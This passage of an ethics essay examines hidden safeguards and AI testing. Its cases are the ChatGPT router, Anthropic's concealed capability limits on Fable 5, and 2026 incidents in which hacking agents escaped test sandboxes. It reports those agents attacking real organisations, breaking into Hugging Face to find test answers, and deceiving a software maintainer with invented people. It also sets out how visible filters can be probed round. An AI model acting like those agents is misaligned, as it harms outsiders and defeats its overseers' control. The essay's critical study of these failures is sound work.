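Users do not elect an AI company, so their main defence against it is to stop using its products. If the company hides a practice from them, they cannot leave because of it.

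### The ChatGPT safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that another model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system could move a sensitive or emotional message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with more care. It chose a model for each message separately, so a switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

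The router was a safeguard, because it changed the answers people received in order to protect them, but OpenAI was also testing it on live users. Turley said the company had mentioned the plan before, so OpenAI had given general notice. However, the answers themselves were not labeled, and many users had deliberately selected GPT-4o.

Answering truthfully when asked is much better than lying, but it helps only users who already suspect something, and it may not help them much. Suppose a woman writes that she can't face another day, receives an answer in an unfamiliar tone and asks which model she is talking to. Her question is a new, less emotional message, so the router may send it back to GPT-4o. If she is then told truthfully that GPT-4o is active, she may wrongly conclude that it also wrote the previous answer.

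In his statement as Willison quotes it, Turley gives no reason for leaving the answers unlabelled. One possible reason is that a label such as "moved to our crisis model" could humiliate someone already distressed, but a label that only named the model would avoid this. Another is that users might judge the new model more harshly if they knew about the switch, which would distort the test. OpenAI could have avoided most of this distortion by inviting people to join a trial in which the model might change without notice.

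Luban's suggestion helps with a third possible reason for concealment, that people would learn to word their messages to avoid the router. Some would have reasonable grounds, since they had chosen a model they liked and might not want software to treat every sad remark as a crisis. Others might be in real danger and more likely to get harmful advice from GPT-4o. OpenAI could protect the second group by continuing to switch models whether or not they agreed, but it did not have to conceal the switch.

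### What Anthropic did to Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier (most advanced) models. Anthropic intended the safeguard to prevent such development, not to learn anything about the model, so it was not a test. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release.

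Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, but Willison (2026) preserves most of it. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests about work such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing specialised chips. It said that this would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic gave three examples of the methods it might use:

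- altering the prompt before the model processes it
- using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of parameters

It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The press gave conflicting accounts of this. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, correctly reported that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting. The original passage shows that the hidden safeguard did not reroute requests and was separate from the safeguard against distillation,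 which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Suspected distillation triggered a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, from the start.

Many researchers objected within hours. On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, and the next day it revised its *System Card* (2026) to match.

| | ChatGPT router, September 2025 | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the change |
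|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A test of a safeguard | A safeguard | A safeguard |
| Requests affected | Sensitive or emotional messages | Requests about developing frontier models | Requests about developing frontier models |
| Who answers | Another model | Fable, with reduced ability | Opus 4.8, or nobody if the request comes through the developers' interface (API) without a fallback |
| What the user can see | The active model's name, if she asks | Nothing | In the apps, a notice naming the model; on the API, a reason for the refusal |

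Anthropic noted in the revised card's changelog that it had replaced the safeguard, and in a later chapter it described the first version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". But it removed the list of methods and the estimate of affected traffic from the passage on safeguards. Anyone who relied on one of Fable's answers on 9 June needs the old text more than the new one, so a developer that corrects a disclosure should keep the earlier version available.

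According to the same chapter, Anthropic gave its own models internal documents about the hidden safeguard before the launch and interviewed them to find out whether the safeguard might harm their welfare. Anthropic says it had resolved the models' central concerns by the launch. The people using Fable received no comparable briefing.

### Did Anthropic meet Thompson's condition?

Anthropic could argue that it was open about the concealment. It hid individual interventions but published its policy of doing so, explaining that other developers might build dangerous systems faster without adequate safeguards. Police similarly acknowledge that they use unmarked cars but don't identify each one.

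However, Anthropic put the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document and gave a different account in its launch post, which far more people would read. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage. In it, Anthropic said it would always tell users when a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus 4.8. It also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards.

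That may have been accurate on average, because the hidden safeguard affected so little traffic. But a chip designer who had read the post and saw no notice would naturally believe Fable was giving its best answer. The post and the interface together would have misled her, even though the card contained the truth.

Users also had no chance to discuss the policy before it applied to them, which both Bok and Thompson would want them to have. Once they did discuss it, the company withdrew it in about a day. A hostile reaction on social media doesn't prove that reasonable people would reject a policy, and some of the critics opposed any restriction on AI research. But Anthropic itself concluded that users should be able to see the safeguards and know the reasons for them.

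The company still deserves some credit for disclosing the change in the card. If it had left that page out, outsiders might never have discovered such a rare and subtle change. If critics punish companies more for disclosing a bad practice than for hiding it completely, companies will disclose less.

### The argument for hiding the safeguard

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

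Suppose a filter catches 90% of the ways to phrase a forbidden request. If a rival sees a notice whenever the filter catches him, he can keep rephrasing until no notice appears. With 20 attempts, he has an 88% chance of getting past the filter at least once, and he will know which answer to trust. If the filter is hidden and weakens answers to the requests it catches, about two of his 20 answers will come from the model at full strength, but he won't know which two. To stop him with a visible filter, the developer has to cover many more phrasings, which means catching more innocent questions.

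Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new filters. The visible biology filter was already very sensitive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8.

The false alarm in that article came with a visible notice, though, and a second attempt soon afterwards got a normal answer. A hidden false alarm is rarer but does more damage, because the user doesn't know to check the answer or ask another model. She can't report the mistake either, so the developer loses its best source of information about how many false alarms there are. Users had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few.

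Hiding the safeguard is also least effective against the people it is most meant to stop. A large rival laboratory can check for it by running the code that Fable writes and comparing the results with those of code from its own engineers or another model. A doctoral student with one computer may instead conclude that her idea was bad. Anthropic had also published the policy, so every serious rival knew to be suspicious.

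Anthropic mainly gained time by hiding the safeguard. By its own account, it wanted to release Fable quickly as well as safely, and a robust visible filter was not ready. A company can't easily justify deceiving its customers to sell them a product sooner. Anthropic could have delayed the release or accepted the extra false alarms, which it did anyway within two days.

Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic should restrict such requests at all. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the company had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, but calls the concealment a serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert did not strongly object to the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, but he suspected a commercial motive because Anthropic had hidden only the safeguard that protected its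 lead over rivals. He also worried that a company willing to weaken answers secretly might one day let a model secretly interfere with a workplace it considered unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done this.

Anthropic also added a reason after the reversal. The original card mentioned slowing dangerous development elsewhere, but a spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protected the American lead in chips and the software that runs them. Both reasons may be sincere, but people can only debate a policy properly if they know all the reasons for it, and some researchers who accept the first reason might reject the second.

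### Corrupted measurements

Hidden changes also cause problems for people who study AI systems. Understanding AI reports that critics feared the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would prevent academics from measuring what Fable could do.

Suppose a university researcher gives Fable 200 tasks that involve building software to train AI models, and Fable would normally solve 60% of them. The hidden safeguard affects 50 of the tasks and lowers the success rate on those to 20%. Fable solves 90 of the 150 unaffected tasks and 10 of the other 50, so she reports a success rate of 50%. Anyone who relies on her result will underestimate how much Fable could speed up AI development, which is the risk Anthropic said it was worried about.

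If the safeguard were visible, she could separate the affected tasks and report both rates. Anthropic does something similar in its system card. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic explains that 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, so readers can see that the safeguards probably account for much of the difference.

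Developers have spent years trying to stop models from behaving differently in tests. It would be strange for them to add a hidden safeguard that changes a model's behavior and let outside evaluators measure its effects unknowingly. If a developer hides a safeguard for a time, it should at least warn evaluators that results in the affected area are unreliable, or give them access to a version of the model without the safeguard.

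### What companies tell users now

Most users would look in privacy policies to learn about tests, but these policies are usually vague. OpenAI's, for example, refers broadly to product development and research. Anthropic's consumer terms of autumn 2025 were more specific about when the company could override a user's choice to opt out of training. If its systems flagged a conversation for safety review, Anthropic could train on it anyway, partly to advance safety research. Users could not learn from the terms how often the systems flagged harmless conversations.

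System cards are more informative, though they are written for specialists. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported how often the model made factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic. Anthropic's card for Fable reveals more. According to a caption on page 246, in a chapter on model welfare, Anthropic measured how positive or negative its models' tone was in "A/B tests run before model deployment". It used 40,000 conversations per model from its chatbot and another 40,000 per model from Claude Code, its programming tool. Some customers were evidently talking to the new model before its release, and the caption doesn't say whether they knew.

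Anthropic analysed those conversations with Clio, which shows staff only general patterns, so the intrusion on privacy was probably small. But any customers who had selected an older model and received the new one still had a claim to be told about the switch.

The card also gives Fable's score on CursorBench. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, assembled this test partly from "external traffic", which presumably means its customers' coding tasks. A customer could learn this only by reading another company's safety document or Cursor's own description of the test.

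Few people read even the documents that companies ask them to accept. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

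People also misunderstand what such documents are for. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy must keep all the information it collects about them confidential. These studies are older than ChatGPT, and students who join a fake network for an experiment have little reason to read carefully. But a developer that wants to treat a notice as consent should have evidence that its own users have understood it.

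The Fable case shows that a notice can be useful even if hardly any customers read it. A few specialists found the passage within hours and explained it to everyone else. Detailed documents let critics hold a company to account, but they aren't evidence that any particular user agreed to anything.

### Disclosing a test without spoiling it

A developer can usually announce a class of test without spoiling any particular one. Next to the data setting, it could list the classes it uses, such as comparing safety messages, having an unreleased model answer live questions, and replaying old conversations. For each class, it would state how long a test can last, its worst likely effect, and how to opt out. If the developer reserves the right to give deliberately weaker answers, it has to say so in those words. The notice should appear in the interface, not in the text the model reads.

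Sometimes even a recent announcement would distort the result, because users would look for the change. The developer can then disclose the test afterwards. Freedom-of-information laws already work like this in part, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, since governments may delay the release of a document or show it only to certain people. The developer should set the disclosure date before the test begins, because otherwise it can always find a reason to wait longer.

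The right delay depends on what users do with the answers in the meantime. In the comparison of two approved overdose warnings, a user loses little by waiting two weeks to be told. But a programmer who is given a weaker design may have built a month's work on it before she finds out. In her case, secrecy might be acceptable for three days but not for a month, even if the longer test would produce better data. If the developer discovers that it has harmed someone, such as a user who took too many tablets because of the new warning, it should tell that person immediately rather than wait for the published disclosure date.

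Some details may have to stay secret after the test ends. If the developer publishes its test prompts, future models may be trained on them and recognise the next test. That is a reason to withhold the prompts, but the developer can still tell users that the test took place, whom it affected and what the results were.

Delayed disclosure doesn't suit a permanent safeguard, because the need for secrecy never ends. Anthropic's hidden safeguard, for example, had no end date after which it could have told people everything. The developer should instead show each intervention as it happens and hide only the rule that triggers it. Anthropic now does roughly this on the API, where a blocked request returns the category of the problem but not instructions for avoiding the filter.

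Twice a year, a developer could publish how many hidden tests it ran, how many people they affected, how long the longest stayed secret and how many caused harm. These totals would help outsiders see whether exceptions are becoming routine, the danger Mokrosinska describes. The developer should group small numbers together if they might identify someone.

An overall rate may also be low even when a practice heavily affects a few customers. Anthropic's estimate was 0.03% of traffic. Suppose that all the weakened answers went to the fewer than 0.1% of organisations it mentioned. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they were unusually heavy users and sent 3% of all requests, the figure would be 1%. Developers should therefore publish the rate among affected customers alongside the overall rate.

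Some information is too dangerous ever to publish, such as the exact gaps in a filter against biological weapons. The developer can disclose it confidentially to an outside body before the test or safeguard begins. An independent body with the power to see the records could have checked Anthropic's claim about false alarms. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan at the start, a short code that anyone can later compute from the full document. When the developer later releases the plan, readers can confirm that it has not changed the aims or the closing date to fit the results.

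Confidential disclosure to an auditor can't replace telling the people affected. If a deliberately weakened answer leads a hospital's programmer to set up a system badly, the hospital has to know which answer was weakened before it can repair the system.

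## May a test put outsiders at risk?

Some tests endanger people and organisations that have no dealings with the developer. A hospital that receives a weakened answer is at least a customer that accepted terms, benefits from the product and can cancel. Outsiders accepted no terms, can't opt out, and gain only what everyone gains if the test makes AI safer. The tester usually can't warn them either, because it doesn't know beforehand whom its agents might reach.

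Suppose a man maintains a free file-compression program in his spare time. During a test, an AI agent sends him a harmful change to the code under a false name. Even if he spots it, he has lost an evening, and if he misses it, he endangers everyone who installs the next version. Nobody is studying him, but the Menlo Report would still count what he suffers as a harm of the research.

### Chosen, foreseen and careless harm

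A laboratory could cause the events of that evening in several ways. It might send the agent to the maintainer on purpose, to learn whether agents can fool maintainers. It might give the agent some other task and an open internet connection, knowing that the agent will bother a stranger in about one run in fifty. Or it might intend to cut the agent off from the internet but fail to check that it has done so.

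A laboratory that intends or foresees harm to outsiders knowingly overrides the norm against harming them, so it has to meet the five conditions for doing so. Many philosophers think intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. A laboratory that only foresees harm can also usually reduce it without spoiling the result, whereas a laboratory can't test whether maintainers can be fooled without trying to fool somebody.

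The laboratory that forgot to check its connection never decided to expose anyone, so it did not override a norm. Asking whether the harm was necessary makes no sense, because the harm served no goal. The laboratory should be judged by due care, meaning the precautions a reasonable tester would have taken. This standard is no more lenient, because someone who overrides a norm may be justified, whereas a careless tester can at best be excused. A tester that avoids learning about a risk so that it can later call the harm an accident should be held responsible as if it had foreseen the harm.

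### What the testers had planned

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and have the resources a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

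In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. Most were part of one sustained attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project, during which it invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

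Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. The rate was higher for Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Those nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to keep their agents off the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. Three models entered the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions.

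Anthropic's first account of the incidents was too mild. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which mostly seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also disclosed that one model had downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic now thinks the models dismissed good evidence that their targets were real, and it calls some of their behaviour reckless. But it also believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

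OpenAI (2026) says its test ran in a "highly isolated environment", where agents could reach only an internal service for installing software. The agents escaped through a flaw in that service that was unknown to its makers, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before OpenAI had realised its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

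| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned internet access | Open | None | Software packages only, through an internal service |
| How the tester found out | A general security alert, three days after the first action | A search of old records, up to seven months later | A security alert, eight days after the break-in |
| Whom it told | GitHub (the site that hosts the project), the users its agents had contacted, and others affected | Irregular and all the affected organisations | Hugging Face, the makers of the flawed software and the owners of other services |
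| What it changed | Paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring | Stopped its hacking tests, then added monitoring and set requirements for contractors | Locked away the main model, delayed training runs and restricted internet access |

None of the three organizations reports having warned any outsider beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have done so, since they did not expect their agents to reach anyone. AISI could at least have told GitHub that it was running hacking agents with open internet access and given it someone to call if something looked wrong.

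### Did they take due care?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to leave out a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of a loss without it, and *L* is the size of that loss.

Suppose a laboratory could restrict its agents to approved websites for £20,000, and an attack on an outsider would cost the victim £2 million. If the restriction would prevent a one in 1,000 chance of an attack, it is worth £2,000, and the laboratory can reasonably do without it. If more capable models raise the chance to one in 20, the restriction is worth £100,000, and the laboratory would be careless to run the same test without it.

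AISI describes roughly this mistake. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, a small override whose harm was foreseeable, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Restricting access would also have taken little effort, because AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and had published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of tools for isolating agents. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone either, because it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents first misbehaved, which was a short time but long enough to pause a test. One of the models in that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among those AISI was testing.

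Anthropic omitted a simpler check, which was to try loading a public web page from inside the test before it began. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet would have helped. Relying on a contractor may explain why Anthropic didn't know about the open connection, but not why it didn't check before running hacking agents without the usual safeguards. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that OpenAI had a similar incident in a test with Irregular, and that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same underlying problem in one scenario. If several developers depend on one contractor, a mistake by that contractor can make all their tests unsafe.

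OpenAI has a better excuse for the first escape than for the ones that followed, because a company can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity broke the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July they were back on the internet.

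The people who handled the July breakdown did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. As OpenAI says, hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, though it concedes that some could have led it to act sooner. Still, a company that runs hacking agents with reduced safeguards has to make sure that a warning reaches someone who can stop the test. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident, so a court may eventually rule on it.

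Some precautions would not have made the tests less realistic. A tester can remove tasks that may be impossible, or let the agent report that it is stuck. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise.

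Testers who now give a model like Mythos 5 an open connection foresee the harm to outsiders and have to justify an override. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI published experiments on 23 October in which Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* adds that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. American agencies had already issued voluntary practices on such incidents on 16 October, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

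Hand's formula doesn't account for the fact that the laboratory saves the £20,000 while a stranger loses the £2 million. In most American states, a company that blasts rock has to pay for damage to the neighbours' houses even if it took every care, because it chose a dangerous activity for its own purposes. Testers of hacking agents are in much the same position, and their victims shouldn't have to prove carelessness to be compensated. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it special access to its models for defence. That is useful, but it doesn't compensate Hugging Face for the hours its staff spent containing the attack.

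### The hypocrite commits study

Six years earlier, in August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu's group at the University of Minnesota had deliberately done something similar to software maintainers. They sent flawed patches, or proposed changes, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They did this to test whether someone could slip security holes into open-source software by pretending to fix it, and they called the patches "hypocrite commits". They used false identities, according to a timeline quoted by Machek (2021) in *Re*, a message to the kernel's mailing list. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they sent five patches from two invented accounts.

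According to MetaFilter's *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), the university's ethics board apparently decided that the study was not research on human beings. But the review process being studied consisted of people reading patches, and the researchers deceived those people to see what they would miss. The board may have thought that the study was about the process.

In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, banned contributions from the whole university. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that no deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel. The objection was mainly that the researchers had lied to people who review code partly on trust, and had used their time without asking. Developers then spent more time re-examining every earlier patch they knew of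 from the researchers. The newer patches that had set off the row appeared to have been sent in good faith, but after the deception maintainers could no longer assume good faith from anyone at the university.

The department stopped the study, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. In a reply quoted by It's FOSS, Kroah-Hartman referred them to a list of specific actions they had to take to regain the community's trust. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department called the project "inappropriately designed" and apologised for the extra work. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* summarises the advisory board's recommendations, which included an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers. The kernel's guidelines now require researchers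 to get the explicit agreement of any developer whose behaviour they want to test.

The study fails on necessity. The researchers could have examined flawed patches that maintainers had already accepted by mistake, or recruited maintainers who agreed to receive a few bad patches sometime in the next year. The second method would have kept the surprise, since the maintainers would not have known which patches were bad.

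To a maintainer, AISI's incident looks much like the Minnesota study, because in both a stranger using a false name sends bad code. The Minnesota researchers wronged people on purpose and AISI did not, but the researchers knew what they were sending and to whom. AISI learned what its agent had sent only after a security alert. A careless test can therefore be more dangerous than a deliberate deception, even if the people running it are less to blame.

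### Permission to attack

Companies often pay specialists to break into their real systems, which is known as penetration testing. In Britain and the United States, this is a crime without the owner's authorisation, so testers get written permission before they start. The two sides also agree on the scope. According to SC Media, the usual terms cover the targets, the systems that are off limits, when testers must stop, and what happens to the evidence. The terms also require testers to report any real customer data they come across.

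The owner can give permission without telling the staff, so the test still shows whether the staff notice an intruder. This would not have worked as well for Linux, whose maintainers have no common employer who could agree for them. And while a bank can allow an attack on its own network, it cannot allow one on its cloud provider's, or consent for a customer whose records the tester copies.

Limits on scope also work only if the tester is willing to respect them. If a human tester finds that his target's name belongs to an unrelated company, he stops and calls the client. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The models in Anthropic's four tests had not been told which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of this incident with added signs that nobody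 had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

A clear written scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it would not have been enough for Mythos 5, given how that model behaved in AISI's experiments. To enforce the scope with such a model, testers need a barrier that physically keeps it away from other people's systems and someone watching who can stop the run.

### What live targets add

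Simple hacking puzzles are a poor guide to what a model could do to a company. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, Ghanem (2025) criticises such puzzles for lacking realism, complexity and defenders. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with varied computers and defensive software.

Simulations can be very informative. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network that imitates a well-defended research company. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The simulation had no security staff to respond, no cloud services and no real users, so the result does not show that the models could defeat a well-defended organisation. A mistake in the network settings also gave the models a better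 starting position than AISI intended. In a simulation, such a mistake makes the result harder to interpret, but on a live network it could have led the models into somebody else's computers.

AISI could add most of what is missing by hiring defenders, renting cloud accounts and paying people to act as employees. This would be expensive, but cost alone does not make it necessary to test on a live target.

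It is harder to make the model believe the target is real. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models always wrote first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the simulation shows. The newer models might behave well if they thought a real person would suffer.

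Testing a model on a live target exposes outsiders to it and may still not show how it acts when it believes that the harm is real. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems but kept concluding that they were simulated, and a model under test could make the same mistake.

AISI's practice since the incident is also evidence against the need for open internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that the institute could resume most of its evaluations after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. If the agents need tools, AISI can put copies of them inside the test environment. It also has to secure the service that supplies those copies, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a service of this kind.

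### Should anyone test on live targets?

A defender of limited live testing could cite Anthropic's admission that its checks before release had not warned it of misconduct this serious. It learned about the problem because models reached the real internet. If testers never try models there, the public will be the first to find out how they behave in the real world. Suppose a fault makes an agent harm an outsider in one task in 500. A live test that stops at the first incident harms one outsider. If the developer misses the fault and releases the agent, and customers give it a million such tasks a day, it harms 2,000 outsiders a day.

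That comparison assumes that a simulation would miss the fault and that the released product would have no safeguards. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents it first reported. The argument also treats a lucky discovery as if it had been a reason for taking the risk. Under Mokrosinska's distinction between vindication and justification, the outcome may have vindicated AISI's decision to leave the connection open, since AISI found something important and apparently hurt nobody, but it does not justify the decision.

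The main argument against live testing is that a test can show that an agent will harm strangers only by letting it try. Limiting the number of runs does not always limit the number of victims. During one of Anthropic's tests, software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company about which the model had no prior information, and the model then used that company's credentials. Small risks also add up across the industry. If 20 laboratories each run live tests with a 2% chance a year of seriously harming an outsider, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, although each can say that its own risk is low.

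Live testing is easiest to defend on systems whose owners have agreed to it. A bank can't find out whether its own security staff would notice an AI intruder by testing hired defenders on a copy of its network. If the bank gives written permission for a live test and the tester blocks every route to other people's systems, the only people whose rights the test might override are customers whose records the agent could open, and the bank can move those records out of reach first.

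A test that attacks or deceives outsiders without the owner's agreement will almost always fail the necessity requirement, because the tester could look for a willing owner. A tester can let an agent read public web pages at a normal pace without asking, because this imposes no more on the pages' owners than any other visit. The tester should not let the agent open accounts, send messages or publish code, because that is how the agents in July reached people who had not agreed to anything.

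## Who should decide, and by what procedure?

AISI decided that its hacking agents could have open internet access. OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a test could continue after an alert, and Anthropic decided that it had to keep its customers' prompts. Each organisation was judging its own case. A developer usually wants the result of its test, holds the data, and judges whether the test is necessary. Even honest staff can exaggerate the drawbacks of an alternative that would delay them by a month and underestimate the risk to strangers.

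Users can't correct that judgement if they don't know about the test. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor makes the broader complaint that generative AI is an extreme case of unregulated experimentation on people, with no formal mechanism for considering the harms. She overlooks the impact assessments that European law requires, but companies write those themselves.

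### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Low, since the company employs its members | Knows the product well | Days | As much as management allows |
| University-style review board | Moderate | Strong on consent, weak on AI | Weeks or months | Strong |
| Calo's consumer subject review board | Low, since its members are employees | Mixed, such as law and engineering | Fast for projects meant to help consumers | Left open |
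| Data protection authority | High | Strong on privacy law | Up to 14 weeks when a company consults it | Strong, but only over personal data |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Moderate, since the company controls their access | Strong on AI models | Possibly days | None announced |

Under the Common Rule, a university's review board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. If the board refuses a study, the university's officials can't approve it. Yet university boards did not prevent the Facebook, Linux or Reddit studies. The boards apparently saw the first two as outside their remit, and Zurich's committee could only advise on the Reddit study. A board for AI tests would therefore need authority over every test that affects people, whatever the developer calls it, and its refusals would have to be binding.

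The board's members would also have to understand AI. USENIX Security, a leading conference, warns researchers in its guidelines that a board's approval does not settle the ethics of their work, because boards are not expected to know computer security research well (quoted in Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*). Where no board exists, Cranor and colleagues suggest asking someone outside the project to raise questions the team may have missed, which even a very small company could do.

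Boards also tend to leave out the people they protect. *Democratic Deliberation and the Ethical Review of Human Subjects Research* describes a system in which experts design a study, a board vets it, and the subjects only consent to the finished plan. A developer could choose two reviewers at random from among its users and pay them. These reviewers could tell the developer whether they would mind being in an evaluation, even though they would not understand every detail of it.

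The law professor Ryan Calo offered a lighter model as a thought experiment in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). Each board would be a small committee of employees, rather than outside consumer representatives, and would follow rules fixed in advance. It would fast-track projects clearly intended to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund. Calo thought the FTC might give companies some legal protection if their boards were robust and transparent enough, but he accepted that companies would have many opportunities to game the system.

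AI developers could easily claim a fast track meant for tests that benefit consumers, because they can present almost any safety test as beneficial. A better rule would reserve the fast track for tests that break no norm, such as replaying conversations from people who knowingly agreed to it.

A data protection authority is the most independent of the five, and it can forbid a company to use personal data. Under the GDPR, it has eight weeks to reply when a company consults it about a high-risk plan, and six more if the case is complex. That may be too slow for a company that wants to release a model next month. The authority could also do little for a programmer who receives a deliberately weakened answer, since her complaint is not about her personal data.

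### What companies have tried

Facebook set up an internal review process after the anger over its emotion study. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced the process in *Research at Facebook* in October 2014. He admitted that Facebook should have considered non-experimental ways to study the question, and that more people, and more senior ones, should have reviewed the plan.

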